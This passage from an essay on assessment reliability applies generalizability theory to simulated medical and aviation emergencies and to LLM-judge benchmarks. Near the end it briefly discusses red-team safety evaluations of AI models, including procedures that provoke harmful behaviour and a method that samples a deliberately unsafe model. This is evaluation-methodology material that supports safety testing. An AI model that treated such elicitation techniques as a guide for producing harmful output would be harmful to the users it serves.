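In the same model, the three general skills were uncorrelated, so students who communicated well were not especially good at examining patients. A total score averages these skills and may look inconsistent partly because some cases require more communication and others more examination. But the case factors were correlated, which suggests that some of the knowledge labelled case-specific also helped with other cases.

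### How a single session mixes content with occasion

In most of these studies, each subject does each scenario only once, and all in one session. If a doctor handles bleeding well and an allergic reaction badly, researchers cannot tell from the data whether the doctor is weak on allergic reactions or had a lapse that day.

In the notation of generalizability theory, let o stand for occasion. A one-session study that thinks it is estimating the subject variance and the subject-by-scenario variance is really estimating two sums:

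Apparent subject variance = σ²(p) + σ²(po)

Apparent subject-by-scenario variance = σ²(ps) + σ²(pso)

Here σ²(po) reflects good and bad days that affect every scenario, and σ²(pso) reflects variation specific to one scenario on one day. The first sum overstates the test's reliability, the same problem as with eleven event sets in one flight. The second overstates the importance of content, because it counts a temporary lapse as a lasting weakness.

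Turnbull, Danoff and Norman (1996) illustrate the second problem. They compared the morning and afternoon sessions of an oral examination and found that generalizability across the two was only 0.30 to 0.47, which they said was "presumably" due to content specificity. But both the content and the time of day changed between sessions, and the candidates may have been more tired in the afternoon.

*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) used data that could separate the two. Twenty-six pupils aged about eleven did two science investigations in May and repeated them in October. In one they found out which paper towel absorbed the most water, and in the other they tested whether woodlice preferred damp or dry surroundings, and light or dark ones. Two raters marked the notebooks from both occasions.

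| Source | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between pupils, σ²(p) | 4% |
| Pupils generally better on one occasion, σ²(po) | 0% |
| Pupils consistently better at one task, σ²(ps) | 32% |
| Pupils better at one task on one occasion only, σ²(pso) | 59% |
| Raters, other effects and residual | About 5% |

If the pupils had done the tasks only in May, 91% of the variance would have appeared to come from pupils being better at one task than the other, but only about a third of that lasted until October. The variance components imply a correlation of about 0.36 between two attempts at the same task, and 0.04 between attempts at different tasks.

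How well each pupil did on a particular task changed over the five months, but pupils did not seem to have generally good or bad days, though the study was too small to be sure. Five months is long enough for children to learn or forget something, so some of the 59% may be real change instead of momentary luck. Most pupils also scored highly on both tasks, which left little difference in ability to detect.

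Shavelson and colleagues still concluded in 1993 that the main problem was the choice of tasks. Cronbach and others objected in 1997 that the effects of task and occasion are usually impossible to tell apart. A reanalysis by Shavelson, Ruiz-Primo and Wiley (1999), *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, supported this objection and found that both mattered. This weakens the case for sorting tasks into similar groups and sampling a few from each, a popular way to use fewer tasks. Sorting reduces the error from differences in content, but not the error that arises when a pupil does the same task well in May and badly in October.

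Webb, Schlackman and Sugrue (2000) reached a similar conclusion in *The Dependability and Interchangeability of Assessment Methods in Science*. They gave eighth-grade pupils a practical test and a written test on electric circuits, then repeated both only a month later. Counting the testing occasion as a source of error lowered the estimated dependability of the scores and changed which sources of error looked important.

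### An experiment for simulated emergencies

A study that separated these causes in emergencies would have every subject manage the same set of scenarios in at least two sessions, some weeks apart. The same raters would mark recordings of all the performances without knowing which session each came from. Three correlations would then largely distinguish the causes.

| Pair of scores | What the scores have in common |
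|---|---|
| Different scenarios, different sessions | Lasting ability |
| Different scenarios, same session | Lasting ability and form on the day |
| Same scenario, different sessions | Lasting ability and lasting strengths on that scenario |

If the third correlation is much higher than the first, performance depends on the scenario's content. If the second is much higher than the first, performance varies from day to day. If all three are low, the cause is either momentary lapses or poor measurement, and a second rater's marks for the same recordings would help to tell which.

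Researchers could repeat the ECG test in a simulator by including two versions of each emergency, such as internal bleeding after two different operations. Marking each action separately would show how much of the error comes from individual decisions.

The main difficulty in repeating a scenario is that doctors remember it. A doctor who missed malignant hyperthermia in March will probably look it up afterwards and be ready for it in May. Changing the patient's age, the operation and the order of events would disguise the repeat, but large enough changes would make it a different scenario. AI models are easier to retest because each run can start without any memory of the last.

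### Choosing what to add

Examiners can design a test before that experiment is done. Suppose there is time for twenty performances per pupil in the science study. Ignoring the small rater effects, twenty different tasks done once each would give a coefficient of 0.43, ten tasks done twice each would give 0.36, and five tasks done four times each would give 0.27. Repeating a task averages out only the error that changes between attempts, whereas adding a new task also averages out the effect of content. So new scenarios are at least as good as repeats, even when most of the error comes from lapses.

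Spreading those scenarios over several days also reduces the effect of good and bad days. In the invented anaesthesia example from earlier, 0.10 of the apparent subject variance of 0.30 might come from how well each subject happened to perform that day. With a different rater for each scenario, twenty scenarios in one day would then have a reliability of 0.57 for predicting performance on other days, compared with 0.73 if the same twenty were spread over four days.

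Adding scored decisions to a scenario is worthwhile when it has only one or two, as in the Canadian written exams, and when the extra decisions are easy to mark. Adding more to a list of twenty is less useful, and Park and colleagues warn that superfluous actions make a case less valid. Better scoring helps most when raters disagree about who is good, as they did in the study by Sinz and colleagues.

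## What additional raters and LLM judges contribute

With trained raters, having a second person score the same recording usually improves reliability less than giving the subject another emergency scenario and having someone else score it. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* cites research in which scores on different cases rarely correlated above 0.1 to 0.3, and describes rater disagreement as a small source of error by comparison.

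For the anaesthesiologists' behavioural scores, the variance components that Sinz and colleagues estimated for the toxicity and hyperthermia scenarios give a generalizability coefficient of 0.25 with one scenario and one rater. Adding a second rater to the same scenario raises it to 0.29, while adding a second scenario with a different rater raises it to 0.39.

### Five ways to spend ten ratings

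Suppose there is time for ten ratings per subject. The table uses the same components and shows what each plan divides them by.

| Plan | Subject-by-scenario variance (2.14) | Subject-by-rater variance (0.42) | Residual (0.81) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten raters on one scenario | ÷ 1 | ÷ 10 | ÷ 10 | 0.33 |
| The same two raters on five scenarios | ÷ 5 | ÷ 2 | ÷ 10 | 0.60 |
| One rater on ten scenarios | ÷ 10 | ÷ 1 | ÷ 10 | 0.61 |
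| A new pair of raters for each of five scenarios | ÷ 5 | ÷ 10 | ÷ 10 | 0.67 |
| A new rater for each of ten scenarios | ÷ 10 | ÷ 10 | ÷ 10 | 0.77 |

The last plan is the best because it divides every source of error variance by ten, but it needs twice as much simulator time as the plans with five scenarios. If the examiner has time for only five scenarios, using a different pair of raters for each one raises the coefficient from 0.60 to 0.67, with no extra simulation or viewing.

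Using more raters requires more training. Sinz and colleagues put nine candidate raters through a two-day course and individual mentoring, and seven qualified. Seven raters are too few to assign a different one to each of ten scenarios, but they can take turns so that nobody scores the same person more than twice. That gives a reliability of 0.75, so most of the benefit comes from not having one rater score all of a person's scenarios.

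### When subjects have different raters

All five plans assume that every subject gets the same raters in the same scenarios. When subjects have different raters, the raters' severity also affects the ranking.

In *Fairness and objectivity of a multiple scenario objective structured clinical examination*, 23 raters graded 169 medical students. At any one station, differences between raters explained 20% to 50% of the variation in grades, and differences between scenarios only 4% to 9%. The small scenario effect is weak evidence against case specificity because the scenarios at each station were variants of the same complaint with the same checklist. For example, a patient's chest pain might come from a dangerous heart condition or from a harmless problem in the chest wall. The 4% to 9% also reflects only differences in the scenarios' average difficulty.

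Differences in examiners' severity can inflate Cronbach's alpha when each candidate has only one examiner. *Assessing the Reliability of Performance Assessment Scores* (2016) gives an example with 90 candidates, nine patient encounters and three examiners, each of whom scored a different 30 candidates in all nine encounters. Alpha was 0.86, but 39.5% of the variance came from differences in examiners' severity and only 7% from differences in candidates' ability.

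Someone marked by the harshest examiner gets nine low marks, and these count in alpha as consistent evidence of low ability. A generalizability analysis of the same data gave a coefficient of 0.57.

Even 0.57 is too high for ranking all ninety candidates. The published percentages imply that this figure leaves out examiner severity, so it only applies to candidates who had the same examiner. Counting severity as error gives 7 / (7 + 39.5 + 5.3), or about 0.14, where 39.5 is severity and 5.3 is the other error left after averaging over nine encounters.

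If the same three examiners each scored all ninety candidates in three encounters, they would still give 270 marks each, but their severity would affect every candidate equally. The coefficient for the whole group could then rise to as much as 0.57.

### Specific events and broad skills

How much a second rater adds also depends on what the raters judge. In the helicopter study described earlier, Brannick and colleagues found that two instructors agreed poorly about broad skills such as decision-making, even after training in how to link behaviour to those skills. For such skills, a second instructor adds more than further ratings from the first. The instructors agreed better about how crews handled particular events, and those ratings were also consistent with one another, so event ratings suit a test with few raters.

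The instructors also recorded specific actions, such as whether the crew kept out of icing conditions. They agreed well on these, but the ratings had low internal consistency, meaning that a crew that took one correct action did not reliably take the next. An examiner would therefore gain more from adding events than from adding a second instructor, who would mostly confirm what the first one saw. However, two instructors are too few to show how well instructors in general would agree.

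Medical exams show a related pattern. In *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores*, Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011) found that scores for interpersonal skills were more reliable than those for clinical skills within a station, but less reliable across stations. They concluded that using two examiners and many stations generally helps.

### Calibrating airline instructors

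In *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*, Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues tested how well 28 instructors at a major airline agreed by showing them all the same 25 minutes of video from a simulated flight. An engine failed during take-off, and the crew then had to abandon one landing and attempt another with little fuel. The instructors marked whether the crew had performed each of 29 actions.

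The average correlation between instructors was only 0.38. They matched an answer key from the developers of the grading criteria on 79.6% of the actions, but an instructor who marked every action as performed would have matched it on 79.3%, because the crew had performed 23 of the 29 actions.

On average, the instructors missed 17% of the actions the crew performed and gave credit for 32% of the actions it did not perform. Their overall grades for the first part of the flight ranged from 1 to 4, the entire scale, even though they had all watched the same crew. Experienced instructors were no more accurate than new ones.

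Some of this disagreement was avoidable. The new grade sheet confused some instructors, and others misread the descriptions of certain actions. Four instructors had unusually low correlations with the rest, and leaving them out raised the average correlation to 0.46. The video showed only one crew, so the study tested whether instructors saw the same actions, not whether they would rank several crews in the same order.

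Raters may also disagree for good reasons. In *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings*, 92 airline pilots rated videos of poor, average and good performances, and the ratings differed considerably between examiners, captains and first officers. Eighteen pilots then explained their ratings aloud in pairs, and their explanations showed good reasons for the differences. Training that only teaches raters to agree could discard some of what they notice.

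Several airlines trained instructors by having a class rate the same videos and discuss their differences. Baker and Dismukes warned that each class then sets its own standard, so two classes can each agree among themselves but grade the same crew differently. They proposed comparing every instructor's ratings with a standard that experts had agreed on beforehand, but no airline had tried this when they wrote in 2002.

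### One LLM judge for every answer

LLM judges are much cheaper than trained instructors, and they don't have to run the simulator while scoring. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) compared seven AI models with two human raters on 120 pieces of Chinese writing by 30 students in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. With two writing tasks of each type and two raters, the reliability coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters.

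Agreement on a single task made both human and AI raters look more reliable than they were. On one email task, the average correlation between two AI raters was 0.65, but the coefficient for predicting scores on other email tasks with other AI raters was 0.29. For human raters, the corresponding figures were 0.85 and 0.54. The models, which included ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, so the gap between human and AI raters may have changed.

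Many evaluations of AI models use a single LLM judge to score every answer, so the reliability ceiling described earlier applies to them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this ceiling with 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, each an AI model with a particular prompt configuration. Nine judges scored the systems' answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 5.

The test items came from three public benchmarks of open-ended requests (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set of items that Anand chose because systems' scores on them differed widely. Three of the nine judges were included only to test how the choice of judge affects the results: a deliberately weak model, an older one, and a second copy of a judge already on the panel. Anand therefore treats the other six, all current models, as the main panel.

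| Item set | Single-judge ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8 | Single-judge ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

The ceilings are for one judge and unlimited items, and the numbers of judges are for thirty items with three runs each. A single judge from the nine-judge panel would not reach 0.8 on any of the four sets, however many items were used. A single judge from the six current ones would fall short only on MT-Bench, by 0.002. The 95% interval for that ceiling runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so one current judge might well reach 0.8 on MT-Bench too.

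Anand recommends adding judges before adding items. That is right once a test has plenty of items, but thirty MT-Bench items are too few. The variance from systems doing better on some items than on others was 6.5 times the variance between systems. Given the published variance components, thirty items limit the coefficient to about 0.82 however many judges score them, so reaching 0.8 takes 25 judges. With all 80 MT-Bench items, about five judges from the same nine-judge panel would be enough, which would require 400 judgments of each system per run instead of 750.

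### Why the judges and the rubric change the ceiling

On MT-Bench, a ceiling of 0.600 means that the system-by-judge variance, which reflects how much judges disagree about which systems are better, is 67% of the variance between systems. At a ceiling of 0.798, it is 25%. The systems and items stayed the same, but the weak and older judges ranked the systems differently from the current judges. A benchmark's reliability figure therefore means little without a list of the judges it covers.

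The ceiling also depends on what counts as a subject. When Anand treated the 14 models as the subjects instead of the 42 combinations of model and prompt configuration, the nine-judge ceiling for MT-Bench fell from 0.600 to 0.404, because some of the differences the benchmark had measured were between prompts.

Changing the rubric can help as much as changing the judges. Anand's generic rubric used one overall score from 0 to 5. MT-Bench's instructions use a scale from 1 to 10 and include reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same systems, items and eight judges, switching from Anand's rubric to these instructions raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with thirty items from 18 to 3. The six current judges also have a figure of 0.798, but this is a coincidence. The experiment changed the instructions, the scale and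 the reference answers together, so we can't tell which helped most.

Running the same judge again improves reliability much less than adding different models and prompts. In the simulated data Kishore used, five runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.93. But when other models and prompts counted as equally acceptable, the reliability of one run was only 0.74, and averaging five runs raised it to 0.78. Four calls split between two models and two prompts gave 0.88.

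Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found much the same with real models. Taking a majority vote over five answers from one small judge raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it kept making the same mistakes. Repeated runs may also fail to produce new answers. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeats were at first exact copies, because the service that passed requests to the models was returning stored answers. If Anand hadn't noticed this, the judges would have seemed perfectly consistent.

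A benchmark with a high ceiling may still be unable to detect small improvements. Anand estimates the smallest detectable difference between two systems as 1.96 times the square root of twice the relative error variance. With MT-Bench's 80 items, the generic rubric and one judge from the nine-judge panel, that difference is 0.54 points on the 0–5 scale. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand found in published papers were smaller than this, with a median of 0.17 points. But the 0.54-point threshold allows for a change of judge, so a researcher who claims only that one named judge scores the new system higher needs a smaller margin.

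### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge can also choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Anand had four judges compare each of 12 systems with the same baseline model on 24 items, showing the answers in both orders. Averaged over the two orders, the reliability of a single judge was 0.93 with the available items, and its ceiling was 0.986.

Judges probably agree more when choosing between two answers partly because the choice removes differences in how they use a rating scale. One judge may use the whole scale from 0 to 5, while another gives almost everything a 3 or a 4. The size of the gap between two systems then depends on the judge, which counts as error even if both judges rank the systems identically.

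The pairwise result comes from a small experiment, with only 11 systems in the final analysis and a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1. Without the oldest models, the ceiling was between 0.954 and 0.974, and the lower end of one interval was 0.824. Anand argues that even 0.824 is above every ceiling for individual scores, but that is true only of the nine-judge panel and of MT-Bench under its own instructions. With six current judges, individual scoring had a ceiling above 0.824 on three of the four item sets. Pairwise comparison is probably more reliable, but it is still unclear how much of the gain comes from the format and how much from the choice of judges and systems.

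Using an LLM judge also introduces error from the order in which answers are shown. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. This advantage differed between systems and was as large as 25 points, so showing every system's answer first would not make the comparison fair. The median of 53 published win-rate improvements was 7.0 points, less than the average advantage from going first. Only about 16% of the papers that Anand checked controlled for order.

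Better judges are less affected by the order of the answers, but they are still affected. Yang and colleagues found that their smallest judge changed its verdict in 32% of comparisons when they swapped the answers. One of the strongest, MiniMax-M2.7, still did so in 14.7%. Evaluators can correct for the average effect by running every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments.

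### When judges make the same mistake

More agreement between judges doesn't always mean a better score, because judges can all be wrong in the same way. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct.

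If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

Effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

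Some items were ambiguous, and the majority of annotators may sometimes have been wrong, but the panel was worth only 2.7 judges even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Choosing judges from different developers did not help much, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each came from two different companies. In Kohli's test of pairwise comparison, the nine judges were also worth only two. So pairwise scoring is still vulnerable to shared mistakes, despite the high ceiling Anand found for it.

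Human raters share mistakes too. In the airline study, the crew failed to use automation to reduce its workload during the abandoned landing, but 64% of the instructors recorded that it had. A majority vote would have given the wrong answer, and adding more instructors with the same training would probably not have corrected it.

Generalizability theory cannot detect a mistake that all the judges share, because an error that consistently favours the same subjects looks like a lasting difference between subjects. Anand shows this with an older set of machine-written summaries that human experts had also scored. Increasing the design from one judge and ten items to nine judges and fifty items raised the reliability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and stopped improving well before the largest design.

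LLM judges are likely to share errors in scoring long answers. On the public benchmarks, Anand found that answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. That may not all be bias, because longer answers may sometimes be better. Researchers need human scores for some of the same answers to separate bias from real differences in quality.

Kishore built a length bias into simulated AI scores to see whether the usual checks would catch it. The combined AI score correlated at 0.88 with the average human score and met every conventional standard for agreement. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared response length with the gap between the AI and human scores. For every 9.5 extra words, AI scores rose by 0.23 points relative to human scores. Better items can also reduce length bias. Anand's selected items set explicit limits on length and format, and the correlation between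 length and score on those items was almost exactly zero.

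## How the use of a score changes the number needed

The number of scenarios a crisis test needs depends on how the examiner will use the score. With the invented variance components and two raters, ranking subjects at a reliability of 0.8 takes 16 scenarios, but confidently passing a subject who is well above the standard takes only about four. Showing that a subject makes a disastrous decision in fewer than one emergency in a hundred would take 299 scenarios without a mistake.

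### Ranking subjects

If scores are roughly normally distributed, scores from one scenario with one rater put two randomly chosen subjects in the right order 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ten scenarios with one rater raise this to 81%, and twenty with two raters raise it to 86%.

Most of the remaining mistakes involve subjects whose true averages are close. With ten scenarios and one rater, two subjects whose true averages differ by a full point are ranked in the right order 97% of the time. If they differ by 0.2 points, this falls to 64%, and using twenty scenarios and two raters raises it only to 71%. A hospital choosing between two nearly equal candidates may not need more scenarios, because it loses little by picking the wrong one, but a league table that publishes exact places does need them.

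### Passing or failing a subject

The relevant error here is the absolute standard error, which is about 0.46 points with ten scenarios and one rater, and about 0.31 with twenty scenarios and two raters. For a pass mark of 5, the table shows the chance that a subject who deserves to pass will fail.

| Subject's true average | 1 scenario, 1 rater | 10 scenarios, 1 rater | 20 scenarios, 2 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
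| 5.2 | 43% | 33% | 26% |
| 5.5 | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| 6.0 | 19% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* reports that emergency care courses commonly assess each candidate on a single simulated patient, so the one-scenario column is realistic. Ten scenarios are plenty for the subject at 6.0, but the subject at 5.2 still has a one-in-four chance of getting the wrong result with twenty scenarios and a second rater.

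If a different rater scores each scenario, a subject one point above the pass mark needs 4 scenarios to keep the risk of being wrongly failed to 5%. A subject half a point above the pass mark needs 14, and a subject 0.2 points above it needs 85. Halving the distance from the pass mark roughly quadruples the number of scenarios needed.

Even when an exam is highly reliable, candidates near the pass mark can pass once and fail on a retake. In *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010) simulated 10,000 candidates taking the same exam twice, with a reliability of 0.9. Of the 1,565 who passed the first time, 458 failed the second time. This proportion was high partly because the pass mark was well above the average score, so many of those who passed did so narrowly.

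Examiners can also choose which mistake to make more often. *Advancing the OSCE* (Pell, Fuller and colleagues, 2013) describes a medical school that added one standard error to its pass mark. In the invented example, with ten scenarios and one rater, this would cut the chance of passing somebody whose true average is 4.8 from 33% to 8%, but raise the chance of failing somebody at 5.2 from 33% to 72%. That may be acceptable for a licence to practise, if a competent doctor can resit.

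### Stopping early for clear cases

In an exam of fixed length, much of the testing goes to people whose result is already clear. A *sequential test* gives everyone a short exam, then tests further only those who score near the pass mark.

Suppose the examiner stops after ten scenarios if a subject's score is more than two standard errors from the pass mark (above 5.93 or below 4.07). If the group's average is 6, about 54% of subjects finish at that point. The others do ten more scenarios, and a second rater watches recordings of all twenty. Subjects then need an average of about 15 scenarios and 24 ratings each, instead of 20 and 40. A subject whose true average is 4.8 has less than a 1% chance of passing early.

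Pell and colleagues tested 228 final-year medical students in two stages. After 16 stations, 197 students were more than two standard errors above the pass mark and had finished the exam. The other 31 took nine more stations. Fifteen of these 31 would have failed under the old rules, but nine of the 15 passed the longer exam. One of the 16 students who would have passed under the old rules failed the longer exam.

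The school planned to move to twelve stations for everyone and twelve more for borderline students. Pell and colleagues estimated that this would take 3,480 station assessments a year instead of 4,680, including resits. Borderline students would get a test with a reliability of 0.80 instead of 0.75.

A shorter first stage saves more but is riskier. In *Sequential Objective Structured Clinical Examination based on item response theory in Iran*, Mortaz Hejri and Jalili (2017) used the results of 266 students in a ten-station exam to simulate twelve first stages. The two best used four or five stations and would have saved 40% and 34% of the cost. Neither passed anyone who failed the full exam. But only 13 students failed the full exam, and it included the stations from each first stage, which makes agreement between the two more likely.

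Mortaz Hejri and Jalili also point out that in real sequential exams, students who pass early never take the second stage, so the school cannot count how many of them would have failed.

### When every subject is about equally good

Reliability is low when subjects hardly differ, even if each score is precise. Suppose the invented subject variance were 0.03 instead of 0.30. With twenty scenarios and two raters, the generalizability coefficient would fall from 0.82 to 0.32, but the relative standard error would still be 0.25 points. No number of scenarios would raise the coefficient to 0.8 with two raters. The examiner could still safely pass the whole group if everyone were well above the standard.

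When Tighe and colleagues gave their simulated exam again to only the candidates who had passed it, its reliability fell from 0.897 to 0.704, but its standard error rose only from 3.07 to 3.18 percentage points.

The same thing happens in the UK's written exams for trainee physicians, where only those who pass Part 1 can take Part 2. From late 2005 to 2008, reliability averaged 0.91 in Part 1 and 0.83 in Part 2, even though Part 2 had the smaller standard error (2.77 points against 3.25). If marks in Part 2 had been as spread out as in Part 1, its reliability would have been about 0.94. The examiners had earlier lengthened Part 2 from about 150 questions to about 270, partly because its reliability kept falling short of 0.8.

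Tighe and colleagues prefer the standard error as a measure of quality. They are right for pass-or-fail decisions, but a low reliability coefficient is still a good reason not to rank subjects by their scores. A standard error of 0.25 points is small for a subject who scores a point away from the pass mark, but it is large for ranking subjects who typically differ from the group's average by only 0.17 points.

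### Giving feedback

An instructor who tells a doctor that they called for help six minutes late is describing one performance, so one scenario is enough, provided the instructor saw it correctly. Sinz and colleagues favour this use for their simulations. Telling the doctor that they generally call for help too late would take several more scenarios. Mistakes in feedback are also easier to correct than a wrong fail, because the doctor can try again the same afternoon.

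Scores used for feedback may need different scenarios as well as fewer of them. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide by Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), recommends questions of medium difficulty for telling people apart, because those spread the scores most. A test meant to find the specific weaknesses of low performers needs many questions that most people find easy.

### Measuring a whole group

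A health service that wants to know how well 100 doctors handle emergencies on average needs a variety of scenarios, but it doesn't need a reliable score for any individual doctor. In the invented example, if all 100 manage the same scenario and one rater marks them, the group's average has a standard error of 0.51 points. Nearly all of that error comes from the scenario's difficulty and the rater's severity, so testing more doctors would barely reduce it.

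If the service instead divides ten scenarios among the doctors, giving each doctor one scenario and each scenario its own rater, the standard error falls to 0.19. With 100 scenarios and 100 raters, it would be 0.11. Each doctor still spends only a few minutes in the simulator, but the individual scores remain almost useless.

Using the same scenarios and raters for two groups removes most of the effect of difficulty from the comparison. The result may still not apply to other scenarios, and in the Delft experiment the benefit of varied practice did not clearly extend to the second test.

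### Ruling out rare disasters

If one bad decision can cause a disaster, the examiner needs to know how often the subject makes one. A crew that lands safely 98 times out of 100 has a terrible safety record despite its excellent average. Most tests of an acceptable subject will contain no bad decisions.

Suppose a subject fails in a proportion p of all the relevant situations. The chance of getting through one scenario without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n independent scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, the examiner needs enough scenarios to make that chance 5% or less:

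(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The formula gives 59 scenarios for a failure rate of 5% and 299 for 1%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models and finds that ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials.

Manufacturers use the same formula to decide how many parts to inspect, as Quality Digest explains. A shortcut, the "rule of three", puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

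The 95% means that a subject with a failure rate of 5% or more would pass all 59 scenarios at most 5% of the time. It is not the chance that the subject is safe, which also depends on what the examiner knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including that knowledge in the calculation, because using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later decisions. For an experienced airline crew that passed all 59 scenarios, 5% is probably far too high an estimate of the failure rate.

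A test that allows no failures also fails many good subjects. Somebody with a failure rate of 1%, a fifth of the 5% limit, would still fail a 59-scenario test 45% of the time. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a similar problem with robots that had to complete 100 simulated tasks without an abort. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% would pass only 37% of the time. When the researchers ran four borderline cases on 300 more layouts, they found that one skill had probably been rejected by chance. An examiner can allow one failure instead, but ruling out a 5% failure rate then takes 93 scenarios.

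At five minutes each, 59 scenarios would take a doctor about five hours and 299 would take about 25. Pooling the results of 59 doctors who each do one scenario is quicker, but it puts an upper limit only on the group's average failure rate, so one dangerous doctor could easily go unnoticed.

Comparing two subjects takes far more scenarios. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts for each AI model.

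### What the zero-failure bound assumes

The calculation assumes that the examiner draws scenarios at random from the situations of interest, that the results are independent, and that raters notice every failure. All three assumptions are doubtful when the crises are written by hand.

Writers choose crises they can imagine and that make a good test. If those crises are harder than real ones, a clean record is better evidence than the formula implies. But if the writers never think of the kind of crisis in which the subject fails, the bound does not cover it, however many scenarios they write. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The prompts can still be good tests, since they were designed to imitate attackers, but a failure rate measured on them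 does not carry over to ordinary use.

Scenarios by the same writers also tend to resemble one another, and the formula for the effective number of judges applies to them too. Suppose 60 scenarios consist of twelve crises in five versions each, with a correlation of 0.3 between results on versions of the same crisis. They are worth about 27 independent scenarios, so if there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 10% instead of 5%.

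Raters also miss failures. The airline instructors described earlier gave credit for 32% of the actions that the crew had not performed. If raters overlooked 32% of disastrous decisions, ruling out a 5% failure rate would take 87 scenarios with no recorded failure instead of 59.

Some tests get more evidence from fewer trials by provoking the failure. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that draws out harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Passing that test once provides as much evidence as passing about 4,400 ordinary prompts, if unsafe models fail one prompt in 1,000 and safe models fail one in 2,000. The two percentages are difficult to find out because the procedure has to be tried on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

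*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights them to estimate how often the original would give them. This can measure a rate near 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, but only for a given question. The method replaces repeated runs of a scenario, but it gives no information about scenarios that nobody has written.

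### Many short scenarios or a few long ones

Short scenarios are better for the zero-failure bound because it depends on the number of scenarios, and they are usually better for reliability too. According to *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills*, one exam for surgical residents needed 38 stations of about four and a half minutes to exceed a reliability of 0.8. Written cases are faster still, and Fournier and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha values above 0.75 from 20 cases and 60 questions in an hour.

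Gleeson (1997), in *Assessment of clinical competence using the Objective Structured Long Examination Record (OSLER)*, objects that short stations assess the parts of a consultation very well but never show a candidate dealing with a whole patient. He concedes that the long case suffers from "the luck of the draw", and asks examiners to record how difficult each patient was. This record can correct for a hard case but not for one that happens to suit the candidate.

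Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) make a similar case about AI in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. A short written scenario states the important facts and offers a few options. An AI agent at work may have to notice the same facts among emails and chat messages, and can act in many more ways. They call their evidence preliminary, but the two situations clearly require different things of the model.

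Long scenarios can predict real performance better than short ones, even with a less reliable total score, if they are realistic enough. Suppose two hours allow either 24 five-minute scenarios with a reliability of 0.20 each or four half-hour scenarios with a reliability of 0.35 each. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.86 for the short-scenario test and 0.68 for the long-scenario test. A test's correlation with real performance depends on the square root of its reliability, so the long scenarios predict better if their true scores correlate with real performance at least roughly 12% more strongly than those of the short scenarios. The extra realism of a half-hour emergency could plausibly make that much difference.

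Long scenarios are therefore defensible for ranking but poor for ruling out disasters. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests that the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran on twelve realistic scenarios. Passing twelve independent scenarios would still be compatible with a failure rate of 22%.

### Choosing scenarios from a planned list

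Many examiners start from a list of situation types and write some scenarios for each. Fournier and colleagues describe an emergency medicine test for which three experts chose cases by how common and severe they were, and varied the patients' age and sex.

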